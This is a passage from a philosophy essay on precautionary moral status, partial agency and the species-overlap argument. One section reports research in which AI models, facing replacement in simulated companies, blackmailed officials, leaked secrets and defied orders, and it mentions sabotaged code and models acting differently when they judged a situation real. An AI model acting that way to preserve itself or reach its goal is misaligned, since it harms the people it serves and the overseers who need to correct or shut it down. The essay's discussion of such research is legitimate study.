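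Beyleveld and Pattinson allow for such conflicts by applying the duty of precaution only where it does not clash with a more important requirement of the PGC. Their general principle is to avoid whichever mistake would be worse. But either mistake could result in an agent's death in the fire, so the principle does not settle the case. The firefighter also cannot choose the man on the grounds that he is more likely to have a mind, because she has to treat both probabilities as 1. One error is reliably worse than the other only when the person taking the precaution also bears its burden.

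*Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* discusses the same difficulty for animals that combine human and pig cells. A precautionary rule might forbid anything that people reasonably fear will seriously harm beings with full moral status. When both acting and failing to act carry that risk, the rule would forbid both. For example, killing a chimera for its organs might wrong the chimera, while refusing might leave a patient to die. The article does not reject precaution on these grounds, since a more careful rule could specify when precaution applies.

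With artificial beings, the balance of risks may be reversed. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* argues that granting moral status to too many of them may be riskier than granting it to too few. One reason to take this seriously is that software is easy to copy. If each copy of a program had a person's moral claims, a company could create a million beings with those claims in an afternoon.

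An alternative is to let a being's moral weight vary with the evidence that it is sentient. *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018) compares three rules for beings that might be sentient. People could treat them all as non-sentient, treat them all as sentient, or multiply the probability that each one is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Under the third rule, a being with a one in ten chance of being sentient would get a tenth of the weight it would have if it were certainly sentient. Sebo finds the second and third rules more plausible than the first.

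A version of the third rule for agency would let the firefighter save the man first if she doubted that the android had a mind. But it would also let Albert discount Brenda's rights slightly whenever he had slight doubts about her, which Beyleveld and Pattinson set out to prevent.

### Pascal's wager and the risk of doing wrong

Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because they would gain infinitely if he exists and lose little if he does not. Beyleveld and Pattinson acknowledge that their argument is a version of this wager, with a categorical moral principle in place of the infinite reward. Their version only requires Albert to change his conduct, so it avoids one common objection to Pascal's, that people cannot make themselves believe something because the belief would benefit them.

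Another objection to Pascal's wager is that the same reasoning supports betting on any god who offers an infinite reward, including gods who would punish Christians. This is a problem for the precautionary argument if Albert is only half persuaded by Gewirth. He might then worry just as much about a rival absolute principle, such as a religious law against giving a machine the standing of a person, and the two principles could require opposite things of him. The argument therefore works only for someone who already accepts the PGC as binding.

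Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the idea that people should avoid an act merely because it might be wrong. He describes Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. He compares her with Martha, who has studied the ethics of eating meat and is nearly sure that it is permissible to order a steak. Suppose the bottle does contain sweetener and eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks Carla still acts wrongly if she uses the bottle, because she risks poisoning people, but Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak.

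Carla and Martha would have different motives for playing safe. Carla would leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha already knows how her dinner affects the cow, so if she orders tofu only as a hedge, her motive is to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Weatherson calls this motive "fetishism", a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Smith. A good person who jumps into a river to save a child does it for the child's sake rather than to do the right thing.

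Albert's doubt about Brenda resembles Carla's doubt about the bottle. Whether Brenda has a mind is a question of fact, even if no experiment can answer it. Weatherson's argument does not cover such cases. He says it is no help to someone who believes that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, thinks there is a real chance that cows have souls, and eats them anyway. He also concedes that the risk of violating the categorical imperative could be a legitimate motive. So his objection applies to anyone who thinks Gewirth is probably wrong but proposes to obey him as a precaution, and not to an Albert who accepts the PGC and is unsure about Brenda.

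Another of Weatherson's arguments bears on the fourth step. Suppose an act is wrong whenever it might be wrong and a safe alternative exists. Someone who knows this rule can never be *almost* sure that a risky act is permissible, because the slightest doubt makes her certain that it is wrong. Weatherson finds this absurd, since people are often almost sure about hard moral questions.

The claim that risking a violation of the PGC is itself a violation looks very similar, but Beyleveld and Pattinson can accept its consequence. Albert becomes sure what he ought to do while remaining unsure whether Brenda has a mind, which isn't absurd. However, they have to use "violation" both for wronging someone and for failing to take the principle as seriously as it requires. If Brenda has no mind, Albert commits only the second kind of violation by ignoring her.

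### Whether other minds are the right place to start

Pattinson defended the precautionary argument again in his book *Law at the Frontiers of Biomedicine*. Coggon (2025) argues in *Minding the Epistemic Gap* that the problem of other minds is a "mistaken starting point", given what Pattinson goes on to claim about how one agent can identify another.

Beyleveld and Pattinson's earlier defence contains a similar tension. They hold that it is equally uncertain whether a human, a chimpanzee, a plant, a computer or a rock is an agent, yet they rank these beings by how closely they behave like agents. If behaviour is no evidence of a mind, it is unclear why it should affect how we treat a being. They answer that behaviour determines what we can do for the being. Albert can respect Brenda's decisions because she at least appears to make some, but a rock has no apparent decisions for him to respect.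 On this account, the "probability" that a being is an agent guides how we should act towards it and does not estimate whether it is one.

In *Moral Precaution and the Limits of Knowledge*, Beyleveld and Pattinson (2025) reply directly to Coggon that he has not fully appreciated his own assumptions or what follows if the PGC is a categorical imperative. They think many writers on bioethics assume that people share certain moral intuitions and can easily tell that most or all humans have moral status, so that only cases such as embryos and animals need discussion. They argue that the PGC does not need these assumptions.

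This is a fair reply on behalf of an argument meant for sceptics, who do not share the assumptions either. But the precautionary argument also seems to need some ordinary knowledge. A ventriloquist's dummy appears to joke, sulk and change its mind, and nobody thinks it has rights, because everyone knows where the voice comes from. Beyleveld and Pattinson presumably wouldn't call the dummy an ostensible agent, but to exclude it they have to consider what causes its behaviour. If Brenda may use what she knows about causes, she can also point out that Albert has a brain like hers, which is a good reason to believe he has a mind. She would then hardly need the precautionary argument for him. To that extent Coggon is right about where to start with humans, but the precautionary argument could still matter for beings that work very differently from us.

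### Whether present AI systems are ostensible agents

The definition of an ostensible agent does not require it to be alive. Beyleveld and Pattinson refer to agents as "it" to avoid implying that they are all human. Their ostensible agents include androids as sophisticated as those in the films *Blade Runner* and *I, Robot*, and they say that a computer behaving like the talking car in *Knight Rider* would have "serious claims" to be one. They suggest that a self-aware robot would probably think of permanent shutdown as being killed. They tentatively place computers with some self-regulating functions much lower, in the same broad group as dogs, earthworms and plants.

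They wrote this long before today's language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and that developers then train to follow instructions. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three conditions that an AI system would have to meet to be a person:

- **Agency.** The system adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals.
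- **Theory of mind.** It has beliefs about what others believe, and can use them to communicate in language.
- **Self-awareness.** It knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by introspection, and can reflect on its own goals and change them.

Ward found the evidence mixed. Language models outperformed humans on some theory-of-mind tasks, but their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although the training data contained no description of it. Ward knew of no test of whether a model can reflect on its goals and change them. Much of the evidence came from GPT-4-generation models, so newer models may do better.

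The untested ability is the one that matters most to Gewirth, whose agents treat their purposes as reasons and can ask whether those reasons are good. Ward's condition for agency is easier to meet. Ward considers it essentially equivalent to Dennett's intentional stance being useful for describing the system, as it is for a chess program.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of a purpose. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Some models then faced replacement by a newer version, and others learned that the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer blackmailed officials, leaked secrets to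 competitors or took similar actions when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal, often despite direct orders not to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

On one Gewirthian reading of the 16-model tests, the models showed ostensible agency because they chose means that suited their circumstances and ends. Wrongly denying their agency might be worse than wrongly granting it, so institutions should treat them as if they were agents for purposes of governance. On the same reading, the models lack full moral standing and humans take priority. If a system's survival threatens human safety, people may contain it or shut it down unless something less drastic would work. Lawmakers might also make companies strictly liable for harm that autonomous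 systems cause, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

This combination is hard to reconcile with the precautionary argument. Beyleveld and Pattinson require people to grant an ostensible agent all the generic rights, and they have no lesser category of ostensible agents for purposes of governance. Humans can therefore outrank the models only if the models fall short of ostensible agency, in which case people would owe them weaker duties. The practical advice can still be justified without ranking humans above the models, at least where a system is doing harm. The police, for example, may lock Albert up to stop him blackmailing Brenda without denying that he is an agent.

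### Behaviour learned by imitation

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, released conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA claimed to have fears and desires. When a stranger says she is afraid, the best explanation is usually that she is. But LaMDA had learned from text by people describing their fears, so it could have produced the same sentences without having any fears. Ward notes that developers train such systems on human data to display person-like characteristics, and that people easily mistake the display for the characteristics themselves.

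Giving reasons is normally the best evidence of agency, but it is also the evidence that imitation weakens most. Human writing is full of reasons, objections and changes of mind, so a model can produce all of these by continuing a familiar pattern. The blackmail results are open to a similar doubt, because stories about machines that scheme to avoid being switched off are common and a model may be continuing one. Models also behaved differently in these tests depending on whether they took the situation to be real.

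A system that learned by imitation may still have purposes. Children learn to give reasons partly by copying adults, and they come to mean them. A model that kept finding new ways to reach the same end, in situations unlike anything in its training data, would be doing more than repeating what people have written. Testing models in such situations would remove the cues that allow a performance to succeed without the ability, as Pfungst's tests did for Clever Hans. It would also help to know whether a model keeps its goals when someone rewords the request. Ward reports that irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's behaviour, whereas Albert would want the jewellery however the question was worded.

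Under the precautionary argument, these doubts matter only when deciding whether a being is an ostensible agent. Once Albert accepts that Brenda is one, he must completely disregard the possibility that she is a programmed automaton. There are specific reasons to take that possibility seriously for a language model, whereas for Brenda it is idle speculation. It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence before calling a model an ostensible agent, including consistent goals over long periods and success on tests that it could not pass by imitation alone. The published evidence described here is too strong to class these models with a brick, but it does not meet that standard.

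Developers can also train a model to say that it wants nothing. Its denial would be no better evidence than LaMDA's claim to be afraid, and a company could make a system look less like an agent without changing whether it is one.

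## What is owed to beings that have only some of the capacities of an agent

Brenda behaves like an agent in every way that Albert can observe, so under the precautionary argument he must grant her all the generic rights. It is less clear what he owes her two-year-old daughter or her dog. Both pursue what they want, but neither can ask whether a purpose is worth having. They are partial agents, which means they have some but not all of the capacities needed for agency. Gewirth thought that partial agents have the rights of agents to a lesser degree. Beyleveld and Pattinson think that they have no such rights, but that people should protect them because they might be agents.

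### Gewirth's Principle of Proportionality

Gewirth relied on a general rule about qualities that justify rights. If having a quality Q justifies having rights R, and Q comes in degrees in the respect that justifies R, then the degree to which someone has R "is proportional to or varies with the degree to which Q is had" (quoted in Beyleveld and Pattinson). For example, someone who works half the hours often has a claim to half the wages.

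Gewirth argued that a being's generic rights increase as its abilities approach those of an agent, which he called the Principle of Proportionality. He applied the principle to children, people with mental disabilities, animals and fetuses. For example, a four-year-old would have a right to choose her own coat but not to decide when to cross a road, because she cannot yet judge the speed of a car. A man with an intellectual disability would keep his freedom in the parts of life he can manage. A dog would have weaker rights than an adult human because it has fewer of an agent's abilities.

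Gewirth gave a fetus no right to freedom, because it makes no choices, but he did give it rights to the conditions it needs to develop into an agent, above all its life. These rights grow during pregnancy, but they are minimal compared with the mother's, and hers prevail in any conflict. He thought a fetus has no purposes and has the abilities of an agent only in a "remotely potential form". The philosopher Evelyn Pluhar disputed this in *Beyond Prejudice* (1995), citing evidence that nerve pathways sufficient for feeling pain exist well before birth. If she is right, a fetus ranks higher than Gewirth thought, though his method of ranking could stay the same.

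In *Challenging the principle of proportionality*, Andersson (2016) asks whether the differences of degree that matter are in the physical constitution that agency requires, such as a developing brain, or in the mental capacities a being actually has. She finds the physical interpretation far more problematic. She argues that on the mental interpretation, a fetus's development before at least the twentieth week makes no difference to its rights. A fetus of eighteen weeks would then have no stronger claim than one of eight weeks, whereas Gewirth thought that fetal rights grow with the length of gestation. Andersson suggests that her argument may also apply to more developed fetuses, but advises caution.

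### Whether a being can have part of a right

Gewirth held that the Principle of Proportionality is necessarily true, but some qualities justify nothing until there is enough of them. If the pass mark in a driving test is 80 percent, a candidate who scores 40 percent does not get half a licence. Beyleveld and Pattinson therefore restrict the principle to cases where having less of a quality than is needed to justify a right in full can still justify part of that right. They argue that agency does not meet this condition, because agents can waive their generic rights.

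Albert claims his freedom and well-being only as means to his purposes, so he can release other people from their duties, as he does when he lets a surgeon sedate him. Waiving a right freely requires all the capacities of an agent, so a partial agent cannot hold such a right even in part. This argument assumes the will theory of rights, which Beyleveld and Pattinson think follows from how Gewirth derives the generic rights.

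Gewirth could say that partial agents have protections they cannot waive. Beyleveld and Pattinson call these quasi-generic rights, and answer that his principle can change only the amount of something, not its kind. Similarly, halving a glass of wine leaves half a glass of wine, not a glass of grape juice. Beyleveld notes in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus* that Gewirth himself called this type of mistake "the fallacy of disparateness".

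A child's potential to become an agent does not give her the rights of an agent. In *The moral and legal status of the human embryo*, Beyleveld illustrates this with the philosopher Stanley Benn's example that a potential president of the United States does not command the army. Beyleveld's later article adds that agents contradict themselves only if they deny the importance of something that all agents necessarily have. No agent is a merely potential agent, so an agent can deny that being a potential agent matters without contradicting himself.

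In *Are Marginal Agents "Our Recipients"?* (1984), James F. Hill criticised Gewirth's extension of rights to partial agents. Beyleveld thinks Hill was probably right that non-agents as such can have at most derivative moral status, which means that any duty to protect them exists only for the sake of agents. For example, a pregnant woman who intends to have her baby should not smoke, because smoking could harm the agent that the fetus will become. If she intends to have an abortion, this reason does not apply.

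An interest theorist would deny that rights have to be waivable, so Brenda's daughter could have a right to food even though she could not release anyone from the duty to feed her. An interest theorist can also explain why a child has some rights but not others. A two-year-old has a strong interest in eating, a weaker one in choosing her own bedtime and none in voting.

This defends the rights of partial agents, but not Gewirth's derivation of them, which is supposed to show that Albert contradicts himself if he ignores the child. Pluhar tried to begin the derivation with any being that pursues what it desires. Beyleveld replies that the argument cannot start there, because a being that cannot make reasoned choices is not committed to valuing its purposes. He is right that the two-year-old could not make Albert's seven judgments. It does not follow that Albert, who can make them, owes her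 nothing, since the argument shows only that being an agent is enough for having rights. But Albert can accept the argument without accepting that wanting things is enough too, so the interest theorist needs some other reason why the child's interests should bind him.

### Status in proportion to the probability of agency

Beyleveld and Pattinson base the protection of partial agents on the same precaution that protects Brenda. Albert cannot rule out that her dog has the mind of an agent but is prevented from showing it. He must therefore do what he can to avoid wronging the dog, unless a more important duty conflicts.

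A person can protect a dog's life and health, which the dog would have rights to if it were an agent. These duties are unavoidably paternalistic because the dog gives no sign that it could waive a right, so the person has to decide on its behalf.

Beyleveld and Pattinson measure a being's moral status by the weight of the duties that agents have towards it, and hold that this status is proportional to the probability that the being is an agent. They assign a probability of 1 to an ostensible agent, 0 to a rock, and a value in between to other beings, depending on how closely they resemble an ostensible agent. A partial agent therefore gets protection because it might be a full agent, not because partial agency itself gives it any claim. Beyleveld expects the practical results to be much the same as Gewirth's.

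One way to judge this probability is to ask how elaborate a story would have to be for the being to be an agent. Beyleveld and Pattinson offer such a story for a human embryo, in which souls move from one body to another and one of them is trapped in the embryo, unable to act. To the objection that nobody remembers the womb, Beyleveld replies that birth might cause amnesia. He says such stories are possible but does not claim they are plausible. Beyleveld and Pattinson think the story is a little easier to believe of an embryo than of a being that will never behave like an agent, so the embryo's potential is some evidence of agency. But because the story is so speculative, they give the embryo only an extremely small moral status.

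### Four levels of behaviour

In 2010 Beyleveld and Pattinson distinguished four levels of behaviour, with the following examples:

| Level | Behaviour | Examples | What agents can do for these beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly like an agent's | "Normal" adult humans, very sophisticated androids | Grant them all the generic rights and hold them to the matching duties |
| 2 | Possibly like an agent's | Children in the early stages of communication, dolphins, whales, non-human primates, some birds | Protect their interests, though it is unclear whether they can waive protection or fairly bear duties |
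| 3 | Shows some of an agent's capacities | Dogs, cats, pigs, horses, cattle, sheep, earthworms, plants, bacteria, computers with some self-regulating functions | Protect their interests, without granting rights or imposing duties |
| 4 | Shows none of these capacities | Rocks | Nothing, because nobody knows what would serve their interests |

Level 3 includes beings as different as dogs and bacteria, and Beyleveld and Pattinson accept that their status can differ. Beyleveld's earlier article gives a way to rank them. All living things behave in organised patterns, some also act from feeling or desire, and some learn from experience. Bacteria do only the first, while dogs do all three. The rats that stopped pressing a lever for pellets they had come to dislike would also rank well above bacteria.

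Beyleveld and Pattinson are unsure where to place human embryos, babies, very young children, patients in a persistent vegetative state and the dead, so they leave them all outside the levels. Any account of partial agency has to cover most of these groups, so this is a serious gap.

### Choosing between two possible agents

Under Beyleveld and Pattinson's rule, a person who must do something to one of two beings should choose the one that the act is less likely to harm. The harm here is treating an agent as though it were not one. So if she can protect only one of two possible agents, and both have the same interest at stake, she should protect the one that is more likely to be an agent.

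Suppose a zookeeper in a flood has room in her boat for either a sheep or a monkey, and whichever she leaves behind will drown. Suppose also that the probability of being an agent is 0.1 for the sheep and 0.4 for the monkey. These numbers are only illustrative, since Beyleveld and Pattinson assign no values between 0 and 1. Leaving the sheep carries a 0.1 risk of letting an agent die, and leaving the monkey carries a 0.4 risk, so she should take the monkey. She should make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.4, because the size of the difference does not matter here.

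Suppose that the sheep would drown if she left it, but the monkey would only break a leg. Beyleveld and Pattinson hold that when the interests differ, she has to multiply each being's status by the importance of the interest at stake. If drowning is ten times as bad as a broken leg, the sheep gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the monkey gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she should save the sheep. If drowning is only three times as bad, the sheep gets 0.3 and she should save the monkey. The two results are equal when drowning is four times as bad, because the monkey is four times as likely to be an agent.

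Beyleveld's fuller version, which he calls a needs calculus, also includes the probability of the harm. If the sheep had only a 30 percent chance of drowning, and drowning were ten times as bad as a broken leg, the simplest way of combining the factors would give 0.1 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.3 for the sheep. That is less than the 0.4 for a monkey that is certain to break its leg.

However, nobody has the figures this method needs. Gewirth's ranking of goods implies that life matters more than an unbroken leg, but not how much more. Beyleveld and Pattinson also doubt that anyone can put moral status and the importance of interests on a common scale without being arbitrary. They leave open how to weigh unequal harms. If no common scale is possible, they would let people with legitimate authority under the PGC decide such cases openly and in good faith.

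Beyleveld gives an easier case in which an abortion would certainly save a woman's life and refusing it would certainly save the fetus. Each stands to lose the same thing, but the woman's probability of being an agent is 1 and the fetus's is much lower, so doctors should save her unless she chooses otherwise.

### Holm and Coggon's objections

Beyleveld and Pattinson wrote their 2010 article in reply to Søren Holm and John Coggon's *A Cautionary Note against "Precautionary Reasoning" in Action Guiding Morality* (2009). Holm and Coggon object that agency is "all or nothing". A monkey either is or is not an agent, and its behaviour does not change which is true. By itself, this objection is weak. A coin under a cup has landed either heads or tails, but it is still sensible to give heads a probability of one half.

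Beyleveld and Pattinson cannot easily give this answer, because their "probability" is only a guide to conduct. This also makes it hard to justify avoiding the more probable harm. The zookeeper was supposed to take the monkey because leaving it was more likely to wrong an agent. If 0.1 and 0.4 do not estimate how likely that is, zookeepers who follow the rule have no reason to expect to abandon fewer agents than if they tossed a coin. The rule makes more sense if behaviour is ordinary evidence of agency, but then Beyleveld and Pattinson would have to give up the radical scepticism they began with.

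Holm and Coggon also argue that a definite agent will always take priority over a possible one, so giving the possible agent moral status is a "redundant token gesture". They doubt, for example, that a sound allocation of health care would favour a patient in a persistent vegetative state over someone who cannot find a dentist. Beyleveld and Pattinson answer that the definite agent must take priority only if the same interest is at stake on both sides. The patient's interest in being kept alive is more important than the other person's interest in dental treatment, and this difference might make up for her lower status. If her status were a tenth of the other person's, she would take priority as long as her interest was more than ten times as important.

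This reply shows that possible agents could sometimes win. But without figures, Beyleveld and Pattinson cannot say when, so Holm and Coggon are right that the theory gives little practical guidance in such cases. Bacteria, however, are protected only against mere whims and lose every conflict with a generic interest of an ostensible agent. People kill bacteria whenever they wash, and anyone who tried to spare them all could hardly exercise her own rights.

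According to Holm and Coggon, the ranking also favours humans, because a truly cautious person would class many animals as ostensible agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that an animal does not need language or any other characteristic unique to humans to qualify. They exclude dogs and cats because, as far as they can judge, these animals do not act for purposes that they treat as reasons. They consider the evidence about chimpanzees and dolphins inconclusive, but they rank a chimpanzee above a human embryo, which is hard to explain as a bias towards humans.

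The extra status they give to potential is more open to this charge. An embryo gets this status because they find it easier to imagine an agent trapped in a being that could later behave like one. But people who believe that souls move between bodies have often imagined such souls in animals. Pythagoras is said to have told a man to stop beating a puppy because he recognised a dead friend's voice in its yelps.

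### Whether a dog is protected for the right reason

On Beyleveld and Pattinson's view, too, beating a puppy is wrong because the puppy might be an agent. Most people would say it is wrong because it hurts the puppy. Suppose scientists found that dogs cannot reflect on their purposes at all, but feel pain more intensely than anyone had thought. On Beyleveld and Pattinson's view, people's duties to dogs would then become weaker, because dogs would be less likely to be agents, even though beating a dog would hurt it more than we had thought.

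Beyleveld and Pattinson list the ability to suffer among the mental capacities of an agent. In their theory, a dog's pain would matter a great deal if the dog were an agent, but if it is not, its suffering gives it no claim of its own. The theory still improves on Kant's, because it at least directs the duty towards the dog, in case it is an agent.

Precaution can also begin from sentience. In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, Knutsson and Munthe discuss animals whose sentience is scientifically uncertain, such as fish, snails and insects. They argue that a decent person at least pays attention to the possibility that how these animals fare matters morally, and is cautious about it. There is little doubt that a dog can feel pain, so on this approach it hardly needs precaution. Beyleveld and Pattinson could answer that they want a principle that binds every agent,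 and that a burglar can ignore an animal's pain without contradicting himself. That is a good reason to appeal to agency when arguing with the burglar, but it does not show that beating a dog is wrong because the dog might be an agent.

### Equal status above a minimum

Beyleveld and Pattinson grade the status of beings below full agency but hold that all agents have the same rights. A chess grandmaster has no stronger right to freedom than someone who can barely plan a week ahead, because agents must claim their rights on the grounds that they are agents, not that they are good at it. This equality is another reason to doubt that agency justifies rights by degrees, since the grandmaster might then be entitled to more of them.

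In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls explained this kind of equality by comparing people to points inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Similarly, people who meet the minimum requirement for equal justice can differ in ability without differing in status.

Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that a two-year-old already has some status as a possible agent, and that this status increases as she develops. If only full agents had status, she would have none of her own until she became one, and there is no particular day on which a child becomes an agent. But there is still an abrupt change once other people have to regard her as an ostensible agent, since they can no longer protect her against her will merely because they know what is good for her.

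Regan set the minimum lower, holding that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, however clever they are. If the sheep and the monkey are both subjects of a life, the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 are irrelevant. If both would drown, and drowning would harm them equally, the zookeeper could toss a coin. If the sheep would drown but the monkey would only break a leg, she should save the sheep, and she would not need to know whether drowning is three or ten times as bad as a broken leg.

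Using a minimum is much simpler than using a graded scale, but a great deal depends on where the minimum is. Someone who wrongly decides that a sheep falls just below it may give the sheep's life no weight at all. On a graded scale, a small mistake about the sheep's capacities would make only a small difference to how she treats it.

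## Humans with severely limited agency

Any minimum level of agency high enough to exclude sheep as moral patients also excludes some humans. A newborn baby cannot plan, a man in the last stage of dementia may no longer know what he wants, and some adults with profound intellectual disabilities never learn to speak. Most people think it would be monstrous to kill any of them for food or use them in painful experiments. Yet many of the same people accept both for pigs, although a pig can do more for itself than a newborn can.

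### The argument from species overlap

Philosophers call this challenge the argument from species overlap. Its older name, the argument from marginal cases, is still common, but it describes some people as marginal, which many find insulting. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any capacity that all humans have is one that some animals have too.
2. Any capacity that no animal has is one that some humans lack.
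3. A being's moral status depends on its own capacities.
4. Therefore no capacity can give all humans a higher moral status than all animals.

Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies* ("The failure of the replies to the argument from species overlap"), holds that the only criteria that all humans and no other beings meet are those that are true of humans by definition or that nobody can test. Being alive, for example, doesn't distinguish humans from sheep, and the ability to make a promise excludes newborns as well as sheep. "Being human" is true of all humans by definition, so it gives no reason for ranking them higher. An immortal soul would be a reason, but nobody can check who has one.

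According to Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, which summarises Horta's work, the argument leaves two options. Someone could keep a demanding criterion, such as the ability to reason, and accept that people may treat humans who fail it as they now treat animals, even using them for food. Or they could reject the criterion and give animals full moral consideration. Defenders of animals rely on the fact that hardly anyone can accept the first option.

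Peter Carruthers tries to avoid both. He thinks morality consists of rules that rational agents would agree to live by. He argues that they would agree to protect all humans, because there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, and because people care so much about their families that a rule excluding some of their relatives would not last. *The Argument from Species Overlap*, a Virginia Tech thesis, rejects this defence and concludes that the argument is sound. Carruthers gives agents a reason to protect babies, but many societies have left unwanted newborns to die without collapsing, and it is hard to explain on his view why those newborns had a claim to protection.

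### Potential

A newborn will normally be able to make promises within a few years, and a pig never will. This potential distinguishes them without appeal to species, and helps explain why a baby's death seems such a great loss. However, a fetus has the same potential, so anyone who uses it to explain why babies have full moral status must either oppose most abortions or explain what changes at birth.

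One argument for giving moral weight to the potential for agency starts from an agent's own past. If embryos have no claims, it would have been permissible to destroy her when she was an embryo, and no agent is supposed to be able to rationally will that. Beyleveld objects that it isn't obvious that an agent cannot will that she had never become an agent. He also objects that the argument assumes her position and the embryo's are relevantly similar, which is what it was meant to prove.

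Potential also doesn't protect humans who will never be agents. Theresa Campo Pearson was born in Florida in 1992 with anencephaly, meaning that most of her brain had not formed. Her parents asked doctors to take her organs for other babies while they were still usable. The courts refused because she was not legally dead, and she died nine days after birth. If potential were newborns' only protection, the doctors would not have wronged her by taking her organs. Her parents evidently thought that taking them would have been right, so her case doesn't refute the appeal to potential. An adult who laughs, has favourite songs and will never learn to speak is a harder case for that appeal, because almost nobody thinks that surgeons may take his organs.

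### Membership of a rational kind

Carl Cohen, who defended medical experiments on animals, argued in 1986 that moral status depends on the kind of being one is, so humans do not have to pass a test of moral judgment individually. His argument protects both Theresa and the adult who cannot speak.

Jaquet objects in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If a job requires strength, an employer may turn away weak applicants, but he may not turn away a strong woman on the grounds that women are weaker on average. Similarly, if moral judgment is what matters, people should distinguish between beings that have it and beings that lack it, rather than between species. This objection does not depend on the first two premises of the overlap argument, so it would apply even if every human could make moral judgments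 and no animal could.

The legal philosopher John Finnis has a version that avoids this objection. He holds that every living human has a "radical capacity" to reason, meaning a capacity at the root of her nature. Immaturity or injury can prevent her from using it but cannot remove it. On this view Theresa herself has the relevant feature, so the argument does not rely on other people having it. But it is hard to say what her capacity consists of. A sleeping man has the capacity to reason because he has a brain that will let him reason when he wakes, while Theresa lacked the parts of the brain that reasoning requires.

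Finnis could answer that something had gone wrong with Theresa, whereas nothing has gone wrong with a sheep that cannot reason. This difference explains why people think of her as unlucky, but misfortune usually gives someone a claim to help, not a higher status. For example, a racehorse with a broken leg is unlucky, but it does not have a higher status than a healthy donkey.

The rational kind does not have to be the human species either. Pruss (2025), in *An argument for the three-species view*, describes an idea held by some modern followers of Thomas Aquinas, that all rational animals belong to one "metaphysical" species. A rational fish would then belong to our species. This view does not favour *Homo sapiens*, but it makes it harder to show that Theresa belongs to the rational kind. Biologists would classify her by her parents and her genes, but if a fish can belong to the kind because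 it reasons, it is less clear why a human who never reasons belongs to it.

### Relationships, and the quarrel over the comparison

Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha has profound intellectual disabilities and cerebral palsy. She does not speak and needs help with nearly everything, but she loves music and is affectionate with people she knows. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), Kittay argues that Sesha's moral status does not depend on her abilities. A mother cannot bring up her child properly if other people are free to treat the child as a thing, so a society that respects the mother must also respect the child. Kittay's argument extends to everyone, because everyone is some mother's child.

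The philosopher Jeff McMahan replies that the special reasons a relationship gives do not extend to strangers. A stranger should consider Kittay's feelings, but also those of someone who adores her dog. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* lists relationships, alongside capacities, as a common defence of disregarding animals. Humans and animals overlap in their relationships too, since some humans have nobody who cares about them and some dogs are part of a family.

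Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum made the appeal to relationships more precise in 2014. They argued that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar mental abilities because the baby can take part in a relationship in which an adult is raising her to be a person, and this changes what she is doing. When a father waves his daughter's hand at her grandfather, she is starting to learn how to greet people. A dog that lifts its paw on command is not starting to learn anything similar. On their view, an abandoned baby also has the higher status, because she is still able to take part in such a relationship.

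This works well for infants, and it could apply to Sesha if her smile at a familiar face is an early form of friendship. It would not cover Theresa, who could not have taken part in anything. It also makes an adult's status depend on whether his behaviour counts as an early form of something more sophisticated, and people who know him may disagree about that with people who don't.

Kittay, McMahan and Peter Singer met at a conference on cognitive disability in New York in 2008. Singer asked Kittay which morally important abilities distinguished her daughter, Sesha, from animals such as pigs. In an essay published the following year, Kittay rejected the demand for such a list and insisted that philosophers know the people they use as examples and recognise what they do not know. She also described how painful it was to hear colleagues compare her daughter with a pig.

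Kittay objects to the comparison partly on factual grounds. Philosophers who have never met people with profound disabilities often describe them as much less able than they are, and some of the old descriptions came from institutions that taught their residents nothing. She also objects because of the harm that can follow when people in authority start to doubt that children with intellectual disabilities have full moral status, and she has reason to fear it. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers deliberately infected such children with hepatitis from the 1950s until about 1970.

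Singer and McMahan can answer that they make the comparison to test the claim that all humans outrank all animals, since that claim covers the least able humans too. Singer says that he wants to raise the status of animals, not lower that of any human. McMahan reaches the less comforting conclusion that the status of animals and that of the most severely impaired humans should move closer together, which would mean some change on both sides.

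Kittay is right that a philosopher who compares Sesha with a pig should know what Sesha can do. But the overlap argument needs only one human who lacks a given capacity to refute the claim that all humans have it, and Theresa lacked nearly all such capacities. Her case doesn't support any conclusion about Sesha, who has abilities that Theresa never had.

### Hidden agency in unresponsive patients

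Another reply is that some humans who seem not to be agents may be agents who cannot show it. To explain how an embryo could be one, Beyleveld and Pattinson had to imagine a trapped soul. An unresponsive patient might still be able to think and have damage only to the connections between thinking and moving, and researchers can look for signs of that.

In the study by Bodien and colleagues, 60 of the 241 patients who had not responded to commands at the bedside passed a test on MRI or EEG. Patients passed if their brain activity repeatedly followed instructions to start imagining a movement and, 15 to 30 seconds later, to stop, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* (2024). The participating centres collected the results between 2006 and 2023, and the bedside examiners did not know the patients' results on the other tests.

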